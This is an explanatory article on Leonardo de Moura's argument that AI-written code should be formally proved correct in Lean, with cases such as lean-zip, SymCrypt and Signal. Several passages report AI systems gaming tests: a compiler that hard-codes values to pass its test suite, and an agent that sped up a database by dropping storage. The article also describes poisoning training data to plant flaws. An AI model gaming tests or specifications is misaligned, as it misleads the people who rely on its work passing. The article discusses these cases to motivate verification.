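# Leonardo de Moura on formal verification of AI-written code

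## De Moura, Lean and what it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking each step, that a program has a stated property. Leonardo de Moura has spent about twenty years building software for this. He started Z3, a widely used automatic solver, and then Lean. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which means that people or AI can write formal proofs in it and a machine checks them. He now argues that AI should have to prove that the code it writes is correct, because people cannot review code as fast as AI produces it.

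Proving a program correct requires a specification, which is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do. A specification can be very small. In The Peterman Post's 2026 interview *Creator of Lean*, de Moura gave the example of a program that reads from an array of ten elements. The specification is that the index is at least 0 and less than 10 whenever the program reads from the array.

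Programmers can also look for a bad index through testing or code review. In testing, they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected, which can expose a bug but cannot rule one out on untried inputs. In code review, a second person checks the code for mistakes, so the result depends on what that person notices. A proof covers every possible input, but only for the property in the specification.

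### Z3 and proofs that break

De Moura studied in Brazil and then worked at the research institute SRI, where his last project was a solver called Yices. He told Gigante (2026), in *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning*, that Microsoft needed such a solver in 2006 and hired him to build one. That solver was Z3, which he worked on until 2013.

Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides logical formulas automatically. Given a set of constraints on numbers, arrays and other data, it returns values that satisfy all of them, reports that no such values exist, or gives up. A Sudoku is one such set of constraints, and Z3 solves it instantly. Security engineers use Z3 to check whether a program can follow a path that contains a vulnerability. They write the conditions for following that path as constraints. If Z3 finds values that satisfy them, the engineers have an input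 that triggers the vulnerability. If Z3 reports that none exist, the program can never take that path. De Moura (2025) writes in *The Making of Lean* that Microsoft's bug-finding tools, including SAGE, caught thousands of defects with Z3's help.

Z3 worked less well for proving that a program is free of a given kind of bug. Tools such as Dafny and Verus let a programmer annotate code with conditions that must hold before and after each piece runs, then translate the annotations into formulas for Z3. These formulas tend to involve claims about all values of a variable, and no algorithm can decide every formula of that sort, so Z3 has to rely on hand-coded heuristics to guess which instances of a general claim will be useful. The heuristics often failed when the property was not trivial, and users complained to de Moura that they knew the proof but Z3 could not find it.

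Worse, a small change could make Z3 fail to prove something it had already proved. De Moura told The Peterman Post that rewriting "A and B" as "B and A" could be enough, if A and B were complicated formulas. Dafny's *What is brittleness?* (2023) gives the example of a function of a few lines that adds two fractions. One version of Dafny verifies it without much difficulty, but adding a line that stores the sum in an unused variable makes the proof fail. The next major version of Dafny cannot verify the function at all.

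Researchers call this instability, and they disagree about how fundamental it is. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, presented at a workshop in August 2025, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues traced eleven unstable Z3 queries to their causes. Six came from bugs in the solver, two from bad settings and three from users' mistaken expectations about how it works. All eleven were fixable, and the researchers conjectured that most of the instability people meet in practice is too. They had picked the cases by hand, which weakens the evidence. But a year later, in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026) cut one form of instability by 94% on the hard core of a standard benchmark with a single change to how Z3 counts its guesses.

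The problem persists. *Sundance* (2026), a November paper on a smaller rival solver, reports that when the Verus developers moved to a newer Z3, proofs broke in Verus's standard library, in its tests and in six projects that depend on it.

De Moura's second complaint is that a Z3 user has, in effect, a single proof step, "solve". If it fails, the user can do very little to steer the next attempt. This complaint would stand even if solvers were perfectly stable.

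### Lean and the Lean FRO

De Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to fill this gap. He wanted it "smaller and simpler than Z3", hence the name. Lean users can spell out every step of a proof, or write only the difficult ones and leave the rest to automation.

Amazon's experience with Cedar, its language for access permissions, supports the design. The Cedar team first wrote its formal models and proofs in Dafny and then ported them to Lean, according to a proposal published by Cedar. Shah, who worked on the experiment at Amazon, said the team switched because, for the harder properties, highly detailed proofs perform more reliably and need less maintenance. In the Stanford lecture *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*, de Moura (2026) conceded that traditional Lean proofs are also fragile and that small changes to definitions break them. But a broken proof is easier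 to diagnose in Lean, because it stops at a particular step and Lean displays what remained to be shown there. A person or an AI can then repair that step.

For its first ten years Lean was a research project, and for part of that time de Moura was the only person working on it full-time. He left Microsoft in March 2023 and a few weeks later joined Amazon Web Services (AWS), where he is a senior principal applied scientist in the Automated Reasoning Group. That summer he and Sebastian Ullrich, who had built the current version of Lean with him, launched the Lean Focused Research Organization, or Lean FRO. The non-profit, whose parent body is Convergent Research, has a five-year mission to make Lean faster, easier to use and eventually self-sustaining. De Moura is its chief architect. It employs 20 engineers, and its supporters include the financier Alex Gerko, the Sloan Foundation and Simons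 Foundation International.

De Moura says no single company controls the Lean FRO, but his employer, Amazon, is a major backer. In July 2026 Amazon announced what the Lean FRO describes as the largest single donation in its history. De Moura is also recommending a tool that he made. When The Peterman Post asked him to compare Lean with its competitors, he began by calling himself "a completely biased person".

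### A tree function and its proof

On 30 March 2026, in a talk at the University of Minnesota titled *Lean*, de Moura demonstrated the method on a small program, `map`, which applies a function f to every value in a tree without changing the tree's shape. A tree is either an empty leaf or a node holding a value, a left subtree and a right subtree. If f adds ten, a tree with 2 at the top and 1 and 3 below it becomes a tree with 12 at the top and 11 and 13 below.

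De Moura wrote `map` himself, in three lines. Here they are with the variable names spelled out:

```
def Tree.map (f : α → β) : Tree α → Tree β
  | .leaf => .leaf
  | .node left a right => .node (map f left) (f a) (map f right)
```

The first line gives the types: f turns an α into a β, so `map` turns a tree of αs into a tree of βs. The second line maps a leaf to a leaf. The third handles a node by mapping the left subtree, applying f to the value, mapping the right subtree and joining the three results.

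This is easy to follow but has a practical flaw. The program cannot finish a node until it has finished both subtrees, so it keeps a record of the node in a limited area of memory called the stack. A deep enough tree can fill the stack. The usual fix is to make the function tail-recursive, which means that whenever it calls itself, the call is the last thing it does. No work is left waiting, so the compiler can turn the calls into a loop. This makes the code harder to read. Lean FRO's *Functional Programming in Lean*, the official textbook, warns that the rewritten program can look quite different from the original.

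De Moura gave the rewriting to an AI with the prompt "Implement a tail-recursive version, and prove it computes the same result." Working without supervision, the AI returned about 70 lines of code and proof.

The new code keeps its own list of unfinished work. One function, `mapGo`, walks down the left side of the tree. At each node it applies f to the value and adds an entry to the list with the new value and the unvisited right subtree. When it reaches a leaf, a second function, `mapBack`, takes the latest entry off the list. If that entry has an unvisited right subtree, `mapBack` records the finished left side and calls `mapGo` on the right subtree. If both sides are done, it assembles the node and goes on to the next entry. When the list is empty, the tree is complete.

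Lean also requires a proof that the two functions eventually stop, since they call each other. The AI supplied a formula for the amount of work left, which starts at 4n + 1 for a tree of n nodes and falls by one with each step. For a tree with a single node, it falls from five to zero, at which point the program has its answer.

Last comes the equivalence theorem. For every function f and every tree t,

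`Tree.mapTR f t = Tree.map f t`

where `mapTR` is the AI's tail-recursive version. To prove it, the AI defined one more function, `applyStack`, which takes a finished subtree and a list of unfinished work and gives the tree that should result once the work is done. It then proved that `mapGo` and `mapBack` always agree with `applyStack`. At the start the list is empty, so there is nothing to add to what `map` gives, and the theorem follows in one line.

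The AI wrote these proofs with tactics, commands that each carry out one or more steps of a proof automatically. Lean displays the current goal, the author applies a tactic, and Lean displays what is left, repeating until no goals remain. The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal with equations already known to be true, and `omega` proves routine arithmetic facts about whole numbers. The AI used `omega` to show that the count of remaining work always goes down.

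### What a person has to read

To check whether the fast version gives the right results, a reader has to read the definition of a tree, de Moura's three lines and the statement of the equivalence theorem, but not the 70 lines. If the simple version does what the reader wants and the theorem holds, the fast version does too.

This is what de Moura means when he calls an inefficient program a specification. Programs are mostly hard to read because of the tricks that make them fast, so a version without tricks can be short enough to check by eye. His Stanford lecture gives another example, a program that counts the ones in a 32-bit number. The slow version takes the last bit, adds it to a total, shifts the number along and repeats this 32 times. The fast version replaces the loop with six lines of arithmetic using constants like 0x55555555, and few people could tell at a glance what it does.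 A Lean tactic proves that the two versions agree on all 4.3 billion inputs. A computer could also test those inputs one by one, but it could not test every input to the tree function, because trees can be any size.

The tree example shows some of the method's limits. If de Moura had swapped left and right in his third line, the AI would have correctly proved that the fast version makes the same swap. The theorem also covers only results, so it would hold even if the AI had returned a copy of the slow function under a new name. Anyone who cares about the tail recursion has to read the code or test it on a very deep tree. Also, not every program has an obvious slow version. De Moura (2026) admits in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that writing specifications "is not always easy", though he thinks it is easier than writing the optimised program.

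### Finding a proof and checking one

The person did not read the proof itself, which an AI wrote. Lean checks the finished proof with a small program called the kernel. Whatever tactics the author used must produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logic. In that logic a statement is a type, like "whole number" or "list", and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel works out the object's type and compares it with the statement the author claims to have proved. If they do not match, Lean rejects the proof.

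De Moura's simplest example is the statement that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if there is some k for which n = 2k + 1, so a proof consists of a k and a check that it fits. Here k = 1 works because 2 × 1 + 1 is 3, but Lean rejects k = 2 because it gives 5. Whoever writes the proof has to find the right k, while the checker only has to do the arithmetic. Sudoku is similar, since filling in the grid may take an hour and checking it takes a minute. For the tree function, the AI had to come up with the list of unfinished work, the count that goes down and `applyStack`, but the kernel only had to check the steps it received.

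So the AI can be unreliable without putting the result at risk. A bad proof wastes computing time, but the kernel rejects it. The kernel also checks the output of Lean's own automation, including `grind`, a tactic that de Moura and Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO modelled on SMT solvers. Its search can be as intricate as Z3's. In the abstract for *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington in May 2026, de Moura wrote that with a machine-checked proof "you do not need to trust the author."

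The kernel is the part people do have to trust, and a bug in it could let a false proof through. De Moura guards against this by keeping the kernel small and having more than one. A fast kernel takes about 5,000 lines of code, short enough, he says, that users can write their own, and some have. Anyone can export a proof from Lean and run it through an independent checker such as nanoda, a separate program written in Rust.

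## De Moura's case for proof in place of code review

Before AI wrote much software, de Moura was already telling audiences that they need not trust the author of a proof. In *Verified Collaboration* (2025), a talk he gave twice in one week that May, he mostly had human authors in mind. A mathematician could build on a stranger's proof once Lean had checked it, and an engineer could change code "without fear" because Lean would reject any change that broke a proved property. He discussed AI at the end, as a tool that suggests the next step of a proof and as a source of hallucinations. He opened a talk at Cornell that November in the same way.

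Then his colleague Kim Morrison showed him a reorganisation of Lean's mathematics library in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had changed more than 10,000 lines. De Moura later called this the moment AI changed everything for him. Morrison also had Claude convert the compression library zlib to Lean and prove that decompressing a file restores the original. On 28 February 2026 de Moura published *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, in which he argued that nobody should have to trust the AI that writes the code.

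De Moura's talks changed too, though not for every audience. On 8 May 2026, he opened a talk at the University of Washington with zlib and the title of his essay. A week earlier, he had opened *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), a talk at a mathematics symposium, with a Lean proof that ChatGPT helped write.

### More code and fewer readers

De Moura's argument starts from the volume of AI-written code. He cited reports that AI wrote 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft, and a prediction by Microsoft's chief technology officer that it would write 95% of all code by 2030. A month later he put Google above 30% and added that Meta was aiming for 50%. Those figures are out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI is also rewriting old software. AWS used it to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL, a decades-old business language, for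 Toyota.

De Moura argues that people have stopped reading what AI writes. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described accepting every change without looking at it. That is one programmer's remark, and de Moura adds that Karpathy is more careful with code he cares about and wrote his own serious project by hand. So the quotation shows that people skim when the AI is usually right and little is at stake. De Moura gives no figures on whether reviewers also skim code that matters, or on how much more of it they now have to read.

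As evidence of the errors, he cites the security company Veracode, which tested more than 100 models and found that 45% of the code they generated failed basic security tests. Newer and larger models did no better. Veracode tested the code before any review, so the figure does not show how many flaws survive review. It also does not show how often human programmers would fail the same tests, and the tests predate the models programmers use now.

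Human review has always missed some bugs too. One was Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back the message plus whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. The code never checked the claimed length against the real one. The property it lacked was the same kind as de Moura's array bound and just as easy to state.

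The Heartbleed bug survived two years of code review and, by de Moura's account, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to fix. He argues that the defences that missed it cannot cope with AI, which he says generates code a thousand times faster. He gives no source for that number, but his argument does not depend on it, because Heartbleed shows that reviewers can miss a serious bug even when people write code at human speed.

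He also worries about sabotage. Someone who poisons an AI's training data, or breaks into the service that delivers its output, could plant subtle flaws in every program the AI writes. Such an attacker could study a project's tests and design bugs that pass them. A specification written independently of the AI gives an auditor something fixed to check the code against.

### Why he does not rely on tests

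De Moura shows how test results can mislead with the example of a C compiler that a team of Claude agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines of code and can compile Linux and several well-known databases. But according to de Moura, it hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite, so it will not work as well on other programs.

He concedes that property-based testing, in which a computer checks a stated property on many generated inputs, would probably catch this. But he thinks a sufficiently adversarial system can learn to pass any fixed set of tests without doing the job. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data, and still passed the tests.

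In de Moura's second example, which is hypothetical, an AI rewrites a library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. The new code passes every test, but one line does slightly more work when a bit of the secret key is 1 than when it is 0. An attacker who times enough responses may be able to work out the key. Tests that compare outputs cannot detect the timing difference, and a reviewer could easily overlook the line. An attempt to prove that the running time does not depend on the key would fail at that line.

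But someone has to ask for that proof, because a theorem like the one for the tree function covers only results and would still hold for the leaky code. De Moura accepts that a proof assistant needs specialised sublanguages for reasoning about timing and memory.

De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", since it covers every input. That is true of the proof, but an AI can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Lorica's database agent, for example, could have satisfied any specification that didn't mention storage.

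### Why he thinks proof is now affordable

Engineers have known for decades that proof is stronger than testing, but have mostly done without it because it took so much work. De Moura told The Peterman Post that verifying a program used to take about ten times as long as writing it. Each later change could break proofs whose purpose nobody remembered. AWS therefore used formal verification only for its most critical components.

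AI can now write and repair the proofs. De Moura described asking an AI to rewrite another person's proofs so that a change he was planning would not break them, though he did not know what the proofs were about. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports on a much larger effort, in which Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. No team of people could read 180 million lines, so the proofs would be of little use without a machine to check them.

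De Moura concludes that AI should write code as fast as it can and then have to prove it correct. Writing code by hand used to force people to think about the design, and he wants writing specifications to do that instead. He also expects projects to go faster. Software for new AI chips might take hours to qualify instead of months, and certifying aircraft or medical devices might take weeks instead of years. These are predictions, and those about certification also depend on regulators accepting proofs as evidence.

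### What a verification platform needs

If AI has to prove its work, people need a system that can check the proofs. De Moura's first requirement is a kernel small enough to audit completely, as Lean's is meant to be, with independent versions to cross-check it.

He also wants the checker to be independent of whoever sells the AI, because a company that supplies the code and also checks it has a conflict of interest. The platform should therefore be open source, and no single vendor should control it. Lean is open source and a non-profit develops it, but the separation is not complete. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) introduces de Moura as a vice-president at AWS, whose business includes rewriting code with AI, as the Toyota project shows.

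In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura announced that Lean now comes with four additional kernels, the programs that check proofs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under the close supervision of a Lean FRO engineer. The official kernel checked that proof. Users' main protection is that they can recheck a proof with programs of different origin.

His next requirement is that code and proofs share one language, so that no errors arise in translation between tools. Researchers had, for example, used two separate tools to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on a result. De Moura told an industry audience in April 2026 that when a group at the National University of Singapore moved the work to Veil, a verifier built on Lean, they found a discrepancy that neither tool had exposed.

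Most existing software is not written in Lean, though, so verifying it requires translation. For Rust programs, engineers can use a tool called Aeneas to translate the code into Lean and then reason about it there. They can also define the rules of a language such as C in Lean and treat each C program as data. In both cases, someone has to trust that the Lean version matches the original.

The platform should also give the AI the kind of step-by-step feedback that Lean gives its users, because an AI told only "pass" or "fail" has little information to guide its next attempt.

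Lean also has a mathematics library, Mathlib, which had over 200,000 theorems when de Moura wrote the essay. An AWS project on differential privacy depended on the advanced mathematics in it. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to published statistics, and the protection can fail if the noise does not follow the right distribution. The AWS team used Fourier analysis that mathematicians had already put into Mathlib to prove that its noise generator produces the right distribution. The generator is now part of a commercial AWS service and is more than twice as fast as a widely used alternative.

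Finally, users and AI should be able to extend the system themselves. Veil's developers built their protocol verifier entirely inside Lean, although it looks like a separate tool. De Moura says they contacted his team only afterwards, to ask for a speedup to part of Lean.

Lean meets all of these requirements, as might be expected of a list written by its chief architect. De Moura also points to Lean's popularity with AI developers. In the essay he wrote that every major AI system with a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had used Lean. That was too strong, because systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal scores in 2025 with proofs in ordinary English. In his March talk he limited the claim to systems that gave formal proofs. Those systems' results are good evidence that AI can work well in Lean, but competition problems are stated precisely,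 while most software has no precise statement of what it should do.

### A verified stack

De Moura wants to use such a platform to rebuild the software that everything else runs on. He would start with cryptography, because other programs rely on it, then move on to core libraries, databases, the code that reads web traffic, and compilers. Engineers would first verify existing programs and later write replacements in Lean with proofs from the start.

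His main example is SQLite, a small database that runs on practically every smartphone. A verified version would come with proofs that a crash while saving cannot corrupt the data and that nobody reading the database ever sees a half-finished change. Testing tools already find many such bugs by causing crashes at different moments, but a proof would cover every possible moment.

He wants these components to be public goods. Anyone could inspect the proofs or replace a component with a faster one that satisfies the same specification. A company could not quietly withdraw the guarantee, as it might with its own product.

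This is still a distant goal. The Lean FRO roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 mostly covers tools that would let other teams verify software, and doesn't list a database or a TLS library. The closest item is Hex, a family of algebra libraries for which people write the specifications and AI writes the code and proofs. The Lean FRO is also working with the messaging service Signal to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code. In a June talk published by Lean (2026), Sebastian Ullrich said that the usual way of breaking a program into statements to prove had not scaled in proof assistants, and that verifying something as large as Signal would be too slow without the new framework his team was building.

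De Moura writes that when each component has a proof against a "shared specification", engineers can verify the pieces separately and know that the whole is sound. But two components can each meet their specifications and still break a property of the whole system. A reader of his essay, commenting on the programming forum Lobsters, called this one of the most common ways for verified code to fail in practice.

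Suppose one component resends any payment request that gets no reply, and another charges the customer once for every request it receives. Engineers could prove both correct. But if a reply gets lost, the first component resends the request and the customer pays twice.

Another reader suggested that by "shared specification" de Moura may have meant one for the entire system. In that case his claim can be right, but someone has to write that specification and prove that the components together satisfy it. In the payment example, the proof would fail and reveal the problem before any customer lost money. The AWS privacy project includes a successful proof of this kind. Each published statistic uses up some of a privacy budget, and the team proved that two releases with budgets γ₁ and γ₂ together use γ₁ + γ₂. Verified parts therefore make it easier to build a reliable whole, but de Moura's phrase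 "guaranteed correct by construction" leaves out the system-level specification and proof, which can be hard.

### AI reviewers and heavier testing

If people cannot read all the code, an obvious answer is to have AI read it. An AI reviewer can examine every change, does not get bored and needs no formal specification. It can also work on the C, Java and Python that companies already have. De Moura's own experience supports this. In October 2026 he wrote that AI agents are "very effective at finding vulnerabilities" in software, including Lean's kernel. In Tau Ceti, the Lean FRO's project for AI-written mathematics, AI reviewers have to approve every contribution before it goes into the library.

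Companies could combine AI review with far more testing. Computers can generate millions of inputs, and a separate AI could write tests from the requirements without seeing the code, so that the tests do not repeat the code's mistakes. Much software also lacks a stable specification to verify it against. De Moura told The Peterman Post that this is true of most of Lean, because users keep asking for changes to what its tools should do. Only the kernel's job is fixed enough to specify fully.

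De Moura calls testing and proof complementary, but he thinks testing gives confidence that is hard to quantify. If the code and the tests rest on the same wrong assumption, the tests will pass. Trying to prove a property forces people to write such assumptions down, and a wrong one often shows up as a step that nobody can prove.

De Moura does not discuss AI reviewers in the essay, but he demands a checker separate from the AI that wrote the code. That would count against a reviewer from the same company, which might share that AI's blind spots. A reviewer from another company would be better, but it could still miss a bug, and nobody can audit a large AI model as they could a 5,000-line kernel. These weaknesses matter most when an attacker is trying to fool the reviewer.

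Even de Moura's favourite examples combine proof with testing. Cedar's production code is in Rust, while its proofs concern a separate Lean model about a tenth as long. The proofs rule out errors in the design. To find places where the Rust code departs from that design, Amazon runs about 100 million random tests every night, checking that the code and the model give the same answers. It does not release a new version unless the model, proofs and tests are all up to date.

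Lorica suggests that most teams start by finding bugs. He cites Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who asked Claude to apply formal verification tools to a software kit for building AI agents. A few prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. This took much less work than a full specification would have, though it did not prove the kit correct.

### Dafny, Verus and other solver-based tools

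Other critics accept the case for proof but doubt that Lean is the best way to get it. One Lobsters reader who loves Lean still preferred tools like Dafny for large projects because they keep code and conditions apart. Verus works directly on Rust, so users don't have to trust a translation into Lean. AI models tested in 2025 succeeded far more often at writing verified programs in Dafny than in Lean.

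De Moura's main objection is that solver proofs are unstable. He argues that AI companies cannot build a dependable process on results that may not be reproducible. AI weakens this objection somewhat, because it can repair a broken Dafny proof just as it can repair a broken Lean proof. If Cebeci and colleagues are right that most instability is fixable, there will also be fewer proofs to repair.

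De Moura's complaint that solvers return only pass or fail is partly fair. Dafny reports which condition it could not prove, which gives an AI a starting point, but it does not show the unfinished proof step by step as Lean does. An AI stuck on a difficult proof therefore gets more information from Lean.

Lean also requires users to trust less code than Dafny does. A Dafny user relies on the translation into formulas and on the solver, both large programs, while a Lean user relies on the small kernel. This is a strong reason to prefer Lean for a cryptographic library that millions of people depend on. For an ordinary business program, a team might reasonably choose to trust more code in return for quicker proofs.

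Lean's users still use solvers. Veil first sends suitable problems to Z3 or a similar solver, and people write a proof in Lean when that fails. Its developers verified all 16 protocols they tried, most in under 15 seconds. Amazon also trusts a solver to answer questions about Cedar policies, such as whether one set of access rules allows everything that another does.

De Moura's case for proof would hold even if he were wrong about Lean, since a correct Dafny proof also covers every input. He acknowledges this in the essay, writing that no platform is guaranteed to be the right one forever and that if something better than Lean comes along, "the mission has still succeeded."

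## What AI-written proofs in Lean have covered so far

De Moura's main evidence that AI can prove software correct is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that Kim Morrison had Claude write in Lean. Morrison used ordinary Claude, without special training in theorem proving or purpose-built tools, and gave it little guidance. Gopinathan (2026) writes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that ten agents did the work autonomously.

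De Moura describes four steps. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of the zlib format. The format is built around DEFLATE, an algorithm that replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives common symbols shorter codes. Claude then ran zlib's existing test suite on this version, and it passed. The third step was to state and prove theorems about the code. The fourth, still under way in February 2026, was to write a faster version and prove it equivalent to the readable one, as in the tree example.

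The main theorem is that for every piece of data under 1 GiB, at every compression level,

`decompressSingle (compress data level) = .ok data`

In other words, decompressing a compressed file succeeds and returns the original.

The 1 GiB limit comes from how Claude built the proof. A common way to prove that a recursive function stops is to give it "fuel", a counter that goes down with each call and ends the recursion at zero. Claude therefore had to prove that the fuel would last long enough, and it chose a size limit that made the proof work. De Moura thought a human engineer would probably have removed the limit, and predicted that such artifacts would disappear as AI and Lean improved.

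By June the limit was gone. In the version on the Lean FRO's slides, the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem covers all data up to that size. The maximum also helps protect programs that open strangers' files, because a tiny malicious file can expand into an enormous one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem would still hold if `compress` and `decompressSingle` both returned their input unchanged, although nothing would get smaller and no other program could read the files. De Moura also mentions proofs for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format, but these are round-trip proofs too and have the same limitation.

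There is other evidence that lean-zip matches the real format. Gopinathan lists proofs about Huffman codes, which give common symbols shorter codes, and about the CRC32 checksum, which detects damaged data. De Moura relies on the test suite for evidence of overall compatibility.

The round-trip theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself. An attacker's file may not have come from any compressor, and the theorem does not establish how the decompressor handles it. The theorem does not apply to the C library that most programs use, because Claude proved properties of new Lean code.

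### Gopinathan's attack on lean-zip

In April 2026 Gopinathan tested lean-zip by fuzzing, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. He removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the C library, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. He did not tell the agent that the code came with proofs, because knowing this might have made it give up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. After 105,823,818 executions, it had found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

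One bug was in lean-zip's archive parser, the part that unpacks ZIP files. Nobody had proved anything about this parser. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and the parser tried to allocate that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program does this check first.

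The other bug was in Lean's runtime, C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and the program can write far past the end of them. When Gopinathan published, the bug affected every version of Lean 4, and a fix was pending.

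More proofs could have caught the parser bug. Anyone trying to prove that the parser never requests more memory than the file justifies would have got stuck at the missing check. But no theorem about lean-zip could have caught the runtime bug, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works. Gopinathan compares the results with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler, in which testing found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation passes.

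The lack of memory errors owes less to the theorems than it seems to. In its report, the agent credited Lean's type system, which applies to all ordinary Lean code. The archive parser had no memory errors of its own either, although it had no theorems. Fuzzers that look for crashes are also poor at detecting wrong output, which a round-trip theorem rules out.

Some weaknesses were known before the test. Morrison (2026) warns in the README for *lean-zip* that a local attacker could swap a folder for a link to another location while the program unpacks an archive. Lean's standard library lacked the operations needed to prevent this.

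### How much people still did

De Moura ran a similar experiment with Radix, a small programming language that ten AI agents built inside Lean in one weekend. They produced about 7,400 lines with 52 complete theorems. De Moura said in his March talk that he had not written or edited a single line, though he helped one stuck agent by telling it to read the documentation for `grind`.

The agents defined what Radix programs do with 16 rules, such as how a loop runs or what happens when a program frees memory. They wrote an interpreter, which runs Radix programs, and proved that it agrees with the rules in both directions. They also wrote five optimisations. One replaces a calculation on known numbers with its result, so that 2 + 3 becomes 5 before the program starts. For all five, they proved that if the original program finishes with some result, the optimised program finishes with the same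 result.

De Moura wrote none of the code, so the agents also wrote the 16 rules. The theorems are only as useful as those rules, so anyone who wanted to rely on Radix would have to read the rules. Radix is also a new language with no users, so the agents could choose definitions that suited their proofs.

With Claude's help, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore formalised the existing borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains, and proved it correct. The borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to data. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. The Lean FRO's slides give an estimate of five to six months without AI, which would make the work about four times faster with AI, though nobody has tested this estimate.

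Claude repaired broken proofs, copied patterns from one case to the next and handled routine cases. Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days. His project needed far more expert attention than Radix.

Microsoft has gone furthest in applying the method to code it ships. It is writing new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Engineers write the Rust as they normally would, Aeneas translates it into Lean, and AI agents write most of the proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces complete proofs for the library's SHA-3 and ML-KEM code, which already runs in preview builds of Windows. SHA-3 computes fingerprints of data, and ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way meant to resist quantum computers.

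The specification for these algorithms already exists in English as a public standard. Agents help translate the standard into Lean, keeping the same loops and steps so that a reviewer can compare the two line by line. The Lean version also runs, so Microsoft can test it on the official examples. A typical theorem is that the fast Rust function gives the same result as the Lean version for any valid input. This specification is much stronger than lean-zip's round trip, because code that did nothing would pass the round trip but fail this specification.

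People review the specifications and the main theorems, and choose the agents' tools. They also review small hand-written models of special processor instructions, which Aeneas cannot translate. Microsoft says AI can greatly shorten work that used to take months, but gives no figure.

Aeneas handles safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler prevents memory errors. About two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software come from unsafe code, where programmers switch off some of those checks. A Google team is building a tool called Anneal for unsafe code. With Anneal, programmers or AI agents write Lean specifications in comments next to the Rust operations they describe.

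### Proofs about compiled programs

The largest set of AI-written proofs about software is in Rocq, a proof assistant older than Lean. Anthropic and Theorem used it for their proofs about 123 open-source libraries, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The results support de Moura's claim that AI has made proof practical, but they also show that AI can write such proofs without Lean.

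Researchers at Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into statements to prove, so they didn't have to write specifications from scratch. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes generated data to part of a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the property to prove was that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for inputs under 64 MB.

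The proofs are about the machine code of programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. The proofs don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries loaded while a program runs, or faulty hardware.

Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs along the way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that some had gone unnoticed for years. But a library can be free of crashes and still return wrong answers. In a separate proof, Claude showed that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib format. This is a stronger property, which a compressor that did nothing could not satisfy.

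In November 2026 Google DeepMind published Lean proofs about libsignal, the main implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about libsignal's machine code.

They proved security properties of the protocol as that code implements it. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that after a theft, a conversation becomes private again once the two phones renew their keys. Earlier researchers had proved such properties of protocols on paper or in models. These proofs are the first to connect such properties to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

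To verify the Signal protocol, a person worked with one agent to write the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. The project took four weeks, according to a Wired report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), and found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and could not complete the proofs. This is a useful check because a specification too weak to be useful would probably have let the old versions pass.

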